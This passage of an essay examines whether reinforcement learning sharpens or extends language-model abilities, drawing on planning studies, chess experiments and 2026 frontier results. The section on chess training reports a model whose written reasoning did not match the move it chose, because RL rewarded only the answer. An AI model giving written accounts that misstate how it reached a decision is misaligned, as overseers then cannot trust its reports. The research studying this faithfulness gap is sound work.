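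Modifying GRPO to boost strategic phrases often raised accuracy. The Qwen3-4B base model went from 9.4% on AIME 2024 to 24.9% with ordinary GRPO and 31.0% with the modified version. Results were mixed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 8.9% with GRPO and 8.3% with the modification. The gains suggest that the phrases are useful, at least to Qwen models. A control that gave the same boost to randomly chosen phrases would show whether the gains came from the phrases' strategic role.

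Wang and colleagues think base models inherit the division between strategy and execution from human solutions in their pretraining data, and that RL rediscovers this division rather than inventing it. They also found the first phase was short or absent in stronger models, including a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen3 model. How well a model already handles routine work seems to matter more here than its size.

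However, larger models may not improve equally at every part of planning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) analyses results on explicit planning tasks and distinguishes structural enumeration, the ability to explore many combinations of possible states, from a more general operational ability. Operational ability rose strongly with model size, with an estimated coefficient of 4.34, while the coefficient for structural enumeration was only 0.07. Prompting the models to reason in writing also improved operational ability but not structural enumeration. A bigger model may therefore plan little better than a small one on problems that require a large search. In the chess models of Shen and colleagues, though, RL did make the search wider, but not deeper.

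### When the written plan doesn't match the move

Chess makes it easier to compare a written plan with the decision that follows. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different kinds of chess data before giving it the same kind of RL. Two of the datasets matter most here:

- In Best Move, the model saw a position and had to give the best move at once.
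- In Best Line, it had to give a good sequence of four to six moves, counting both players, and then estimate how much the position would change.

Both main versions also included smaller amounts of other chess data. During RL, the model wrote out its reasoning and earned rewards on four tasks, including choosing a move and listing a piece's legal moves.

Training on best moves led to the strongest play, but during RL the model began to discuss some moves and then play a good move that didn't follow from the discussion. Training on lines led to comparable play, steadier RL and reasoning that mostly agreed with the chosen move. The best model overall was trained on best moves first and then on lines.

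Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Best Move model had learned to choose moves internally but not to explain them. RL rewarded only the answer, so a model that was already able to choose a good move could earn the reward whatever it wrote beforehand. The Best Line model had been trained to follow a position through several moves, which gave it a more useful way to reason in writing.

Both models had 7 billion parameters and came from the same starting model, so size can't explain the difference. The training data used before RL determined whether the written reasoning was a believable account of the decision. This is a problem for any study that measures planning by counting strategic phrases, because a model can write about strategy while deciding some other way.

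Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. Agreement doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the answer, since a model could choose a move first and write a consistent justification afterward. A stronger test would be to alter the written reasoning partway through and check whether the final move changes with it.

Training the model on descriptions of complete searches gave poor results. Dionisopoulos and colleagues generated these descriptions with a program that put a chess engine's search into words, including the branches it rejected, but most of the text was stock phrasing. After training on similar examples, a 0.5-billion-parameter test model could predict 71% of the tokens with near certainty, compared with 24% for Best Line. Good planning data apparently has to make the model work out the moves, not just describe the procedure.

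The final model beat gpt-oss-120b on several chess tasks but played poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect it had seen too few openings. Their tests are therefore better evidence of skill in single positions than of an ability to plan a whole game. The researchers also found no clear trend in how stronger models used reasoning strategies during RL, whereas Wang and colleagues saw the variety of strategies increase in mathematics.

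### Size, pretraining or RL

Within a model family, larger models generally show stronger internal planning, but differences between families can outweigh size. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters prepared its rhyme at the line break. Llama-3, with almost eight times as many parameters, did not in Ma and Rui's tests, and neither did the newer 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3. Something in the models' design or pretraining must therefore matter, though nobody has identified it.

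RL is unlikely to have created this mechanism, because Maar and colleagues found it in the base versions of both Gemma models. Later training can still strengthen or redirect planning. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, base models did slightly better than instruction-tuned ones on the English article task, but only the instruction-tuned models learned to write "is" reliably on the verb task. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, since the verb task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

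*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar comparison at only 2 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model planned on 13 tasks and solved them all, while the base model solved 7. Because the tuned model solved every task, the base model could only tie or do worse. The base model often planned too, but sometimes had competing plans. On a problem about tetrahedral numbers, both versions prepared to write "2", but the base model also prepared to write a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. The example shows how later training can improve planning by helping a model choose better among plans it already has, which is a form of sharpening.

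None of these internal tests compares the same model before and after RLVR, but Hanna and Ameisen give a reason to expect an effect. In pretraining, a model that would have written "a" before "accountant" is still given the correct "an" when it predicts the next word, so failing to plan ahead does little harm. In RL, it has to continue from its own mistake. This could train the model to plan more, especially in long answers, but it remains a hypothesis.

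The small-model coverage studies could easily have missed internal planning, because they scored only final answers. Short-range planning appears in models of the sizes they used, so size was not the main obstacle to finding it. Strategy was also visible in the written output of models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The studies' heavy reliance on Qwen models may have mattered more than size, because a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model prepares its rhymes at the line break, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model doesn't.

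In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, but a solution to a hard mathematics problem can run to tens of thousands of tokens. A much larger model might choose a proof strategy internally and keep to it throughout, and none of the tests on open models would have detected that. To find out whether RL produces such planning at scale, researchers could train base models of several sizes with the same RL recipe. Before and after training, they could change each model's representation of its intended strategy and measure how much of the solution changes.

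## What closed frontier systems can and cannot show

Only the leading developers can compare their strongest models before and after reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to finished models but keep the base models private, and they disclose little about the problems or compute they use for RL. An outsider can sample GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, a thousand times on one problem, but only OpenAI can do the same with the version from before RL. Comparing one finished model with the next doesn't help much, because pretraining, RL and the surrounding software may all have changed between them. OpenAI could settle the question for Astra without releasing any weights, by publishing pass@k curves for the model before and after RL.

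The results themselves are public, and some of them go far beyond what any earlier system could do.

### A Millennium Prize problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations describing how fluids move allow a fluid's speed to grow without limit in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth force acts on it. The question had been open for about 90 years. A computer checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that programs can verify.

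The proof came from an unreleased model, more capable than Astra, running as a large number of agents. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

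OpenAI's researchers steered the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, the researchers moved agents over from other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

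The agents also had a human method to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that blows up. Their construction needed an irregular force, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. OpenAI's system found a way to make the force smooth, which was the last remaining step.

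Other successes have been reported. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions in passing that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude.

These are new abilities of the whole system, but not necessarily discoveries in the sense used in the coverage studies. A proof can be new to mathematics even if the base model would write it once in a billion attempts. A small model that learns a method its base model never used has made a discovery in the coverage studies' sense, even if the method is already in textbooks.

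### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize (2026) launched it in March, people could solve every game, and ARC Prize put frontier AI's score at 0.26%. The May scores below come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from Faisal's report.

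| 2026 | Model | Standard setup (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Opus 4.7 | 0.18 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

In the standard setup, only the notes a model writes carry over from one move to the next. With the provider adapter, its hidden reasoning carries over too, and software condenses the history when it gets too long. The weights are the same in both setups. At "low" reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% without the adapter and 98.0% with it.

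OpenAI had seen the same effect in July, when two settings of this kind tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With them, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. So a model may have an ability that the test setup keeps it from using, and the spring models were probably better at these games than their scores suggest. But memory can't explain all of the improvement, because the best score on the standard setup also rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about four months.

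Astra wrote plans in its notes, listing several moves in order before making them. Nobody has reported testing whether changing those notes changes the moves, although the large gain from keeping earlier reasoning suggests that the model uses it.

### Many attempts and a way to check them

Without improving the model, a developer can solve a very hard problem by making enough attempts and picking out the one that works. Suppose one attempt at a proof takes a million tokens, so 130 billion tokens allow 130,000 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would have a 73% chance of finding the proof. In a coverage test with 1,024 attempts, the same model would have a 1% chance, and the experimenter would almost certainly record the problem as unsolvable.

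Keeping partial results helps even more. If a proof has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right once in 100 tries, a complete attempt succeeds once in 10⁴⁰ tries. If the agents can recognise a correct step and build on it, they need about 100 tries per step, or 2,000 in total. Giving credit for intermediate steps in RL saves effort in the same way.

OpenAI's account fits this second picture better, since the agents exchanged results and later prompts drew on them. But the Lean work came after the agents had found the proof, and took another 17 hours, so during the search they apparently had to judge much of each other's work themselves. That takes mathematical skill, which means the number of attempts is only part of the explanation.

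In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Noam Brown*, 2026), Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, described them as a way to spend more compute on a problem in parallel. He said they are much faster than one long line of reasoning but less efficient, because no single agent has the whole context. He also said that there isn't yet good science on how such systems behave at this scale. OpenAI's account doesn't include the obvious control, which would be to give an older model the same 10,000 agents and prompts.

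Brute force explains the game results less well. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A player who tried moves until something worked would have used far more actions. Astra may have compared many plans in its hidden reasoning. In a separate test where ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote search programs for individual games. But such a search only helps if the model has already worked out the rules.

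### How much of this RL did

OpenAI says it had been training the new model since 28 August and by 1 September was impressed enough to try it on every open Millennium problem. Four days is very short for pretraining a frontier model, so this was probably a later stage of training on an existing base model. RL is the natural guess, though OpenAI doesn't confirm this. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from a rival team's use of its products had helped improve its models.

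Developers have disclosed little about how much RL they do. *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, a 2025 interview with two Anthropic researchers, is one of the few public discussions. According to a listener's notes on it, *My favourite AI podcast yet*, spending on RL was still far below spending on base models. That December, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies building RL environments, in which models practise tasks such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. The RL behind the 2026 systems may therefore have been much broader than the RL in published studies, but no published figures show how broad.

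Mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL, also complicates the comparison. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, who trains models for a living, discussed it with Patel in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* in September 2026. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese report on the conversation, Millidge said RL had worked better than most people expected because developers now put large amounts of synthetic reasoning into mid-training. He said this alone brings a model about 80% of the way to its final RL checkpoint.

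Millidge's 80% is a rough figure with no stated measure, but if it is close to right, how much RL seems to add depends heavily on the starting point. RL would seem to add little if gains were measured from the end of mid-training, but measuring from the end of pretraining would credit RL with what mid-training did.

The second measurement could understate RL's contribution, because earlier models trained with RL may have written much of the synthetic reasoning. RL makes a rare solution common in one model, the next model learns it as ordinary training text, and RL may then be able to find solutions that were too rare before. Even if each round of RL only made solutions the model already produced more likely, the series as a whole could learn to solve new problems. The small-model studies can't detect this because they cover one round on one base model.

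Researchers can test some of these ideas on an open system. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition with an open-weight Qwen model of 176 billion parameters. The competition used different games from those in the table above, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and learned about each game only through these files and its context. One of the selected submissions switched to weights with additional RL after six of its nine hours. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together.

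Other researchers could run this agent many times on each game, with and without the extra RL, to get the comparison that is missing for Astra. That comparison still wouldn't show the effect of any RL the Qwen model had before its release. Elaborate software also isn't always the main reason an agent does well. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning entry built on Gemma-4-31B whose best run had all its extra components switched off.

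### What people who train models think

The three researchers in the September conversation expect more from RL than the small-model studies suggest. Millidge said that RL already generalises in practice beyond the tasks it trains on. Schulman said that it generalises from tasks a program can check to tasks that are harder to check, and that there had been no reason to expect this. If they are right, frontier RL differs from academic RL in an important way, because training on 7,500 competition problems gives a model little opportunity to learn anything so general.

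Some of what they described is still compatible with sharpening. O'Neill said that a model's pass rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90% during RL, and that progress looks smooth only because it averages over dozens of such jumps. But a model with a 0.5% pass rate already has a 72% chance of solving the task within 256 attempts and a 99% chance within 1,024. A coverage test would therefore show no change, even though anyone using the model would notice a dramatic improvement.

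Schulman also said that RL reduces variety. Trained models reuse the same themes and character names in fiction. This resembles the narrowing that Zhou and Li measured in Countdown, although repetitive fiction doesn't mean a model has lost the ability to solve mathematics problems. O'Neill added that RL changes a model's weights very little, which protects its older abilities but limits how much new knowledge it can learn.

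These are impressions from people with relevant experience, and none included coverage measurements. They are some evidence that RL generalises, but much weaker evidence about whether the base models could already do the same things occasionally.

### Doubts about returns and reach

Ord's 2025 estimate that large gains in accuracy need about 10,000 times more RL compute is one reason for doubt. He makes a related argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, each token can give the model up to about 16 bits of information, or roughly 11 once it knows how common each token is. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit for a whole answer. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average amount is

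H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is one bit when p is 50% and about 0.01 bits when p is 0.1%. For a 10,000-token answer, even the best case provides only 1/160,000 as much information per token as the upper limit for pretraining.

Millidge makes nearly the opposite point about the same single bit. Supervised training pushes a model to match every token of an example, including many that don't matter, while the reward in RL depends only on whether the answer was right. Both arguments can be true, in which case RL would be good at choosing among things a model already knows and slow at teaching it anything that takes a lot of information to describe. This is close to what the small-model studies found.

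Other critics doubt how far the results extend. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* described frontier reasoning as still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". For short puzzle games, this now looks wrong, unless developers trained on many similar games, which outsiders can't check. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra impressive but expected it to do best where answers are verifiable and to have many problems with open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in November 2026 that the gap between AI's performance on these two kinds of task was growing.

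The mathematics and game results can't refute this. A proof is either valid or not, and ARC Prize describes its games as deterministic, with closed-ended goals. RLVR needs a checker during training, and a search through thousands of attempts needs a way to recognise success, so both methods are strongest on tasks where success can be checked. Where nobody can easily tell good work from bad, progress depends on the generalisation Schulman described, and the two headline results of 2026 provide almost no evidence about that.

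### Using this evidence in a forecast

Anyone forecasting AI capabilities should give the recent record of frontier systems much more weight than coverage studies of 7-billion-parameter models, because those studies hold the base model fixed while developers change theirs. In May 2026, a forecaster who treated "RL only sharpens" as a limit on AI progress, or who extrapolated from the scores of 0.26% and 0.43%, would have had no reason to expect a score above 60% on ARC-AGI-3 by September.

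The record is only moderate evidence on the narrower question of whether RL expands what a base model can solve. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that RL at frontier scale produces a lot of discovery, and considers the 2026 results twice as likely if it does. The forecaster should then raise that probability to 46%. A much larger increase would be justified only if the results were very unlikely under sharpening, but better pretraining, synthetic data and an enormous number of attempts could also have produced them.

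Sharpening can support quite aggressive forecasts. If RL turns occasional successes into reliable ones, what a system can do today in thousands of attempts suggests what a later model will do in one. Patel similarly says in the interview with Brown that spending more compute on a problem gives an early look at the abilities of future models. On this view, proofs like one that cost several million dollars in September 2026 may soon be cheap, at least for problems where the developer can collect the successes and train on them.

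Small-model results are most useful for predicting what more RL will do to a particular model. If a developer announces a longer RL run on an existing base model, accuracy should rise most on tasks the model already solves sometimes, and least on tasks where every attempt fails, unless the training includes partial credit or easier versions of those tasks. If the developer instead announces a new base model, small-model studies are of little help in predicting its limits.

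First impressions of a new model also tend to be somewhat too favorable. Schulman described a cycle in which people are amazed by a release and then, after about a month of use, start to notice its poor judgement. Millidge raises a related worry, that there will be a lasting gap between performance in test environments and in real work, though he considers this unlikely. A forecaster can watch for such a gap by tracking how models do on long, messy tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark or a training environment.
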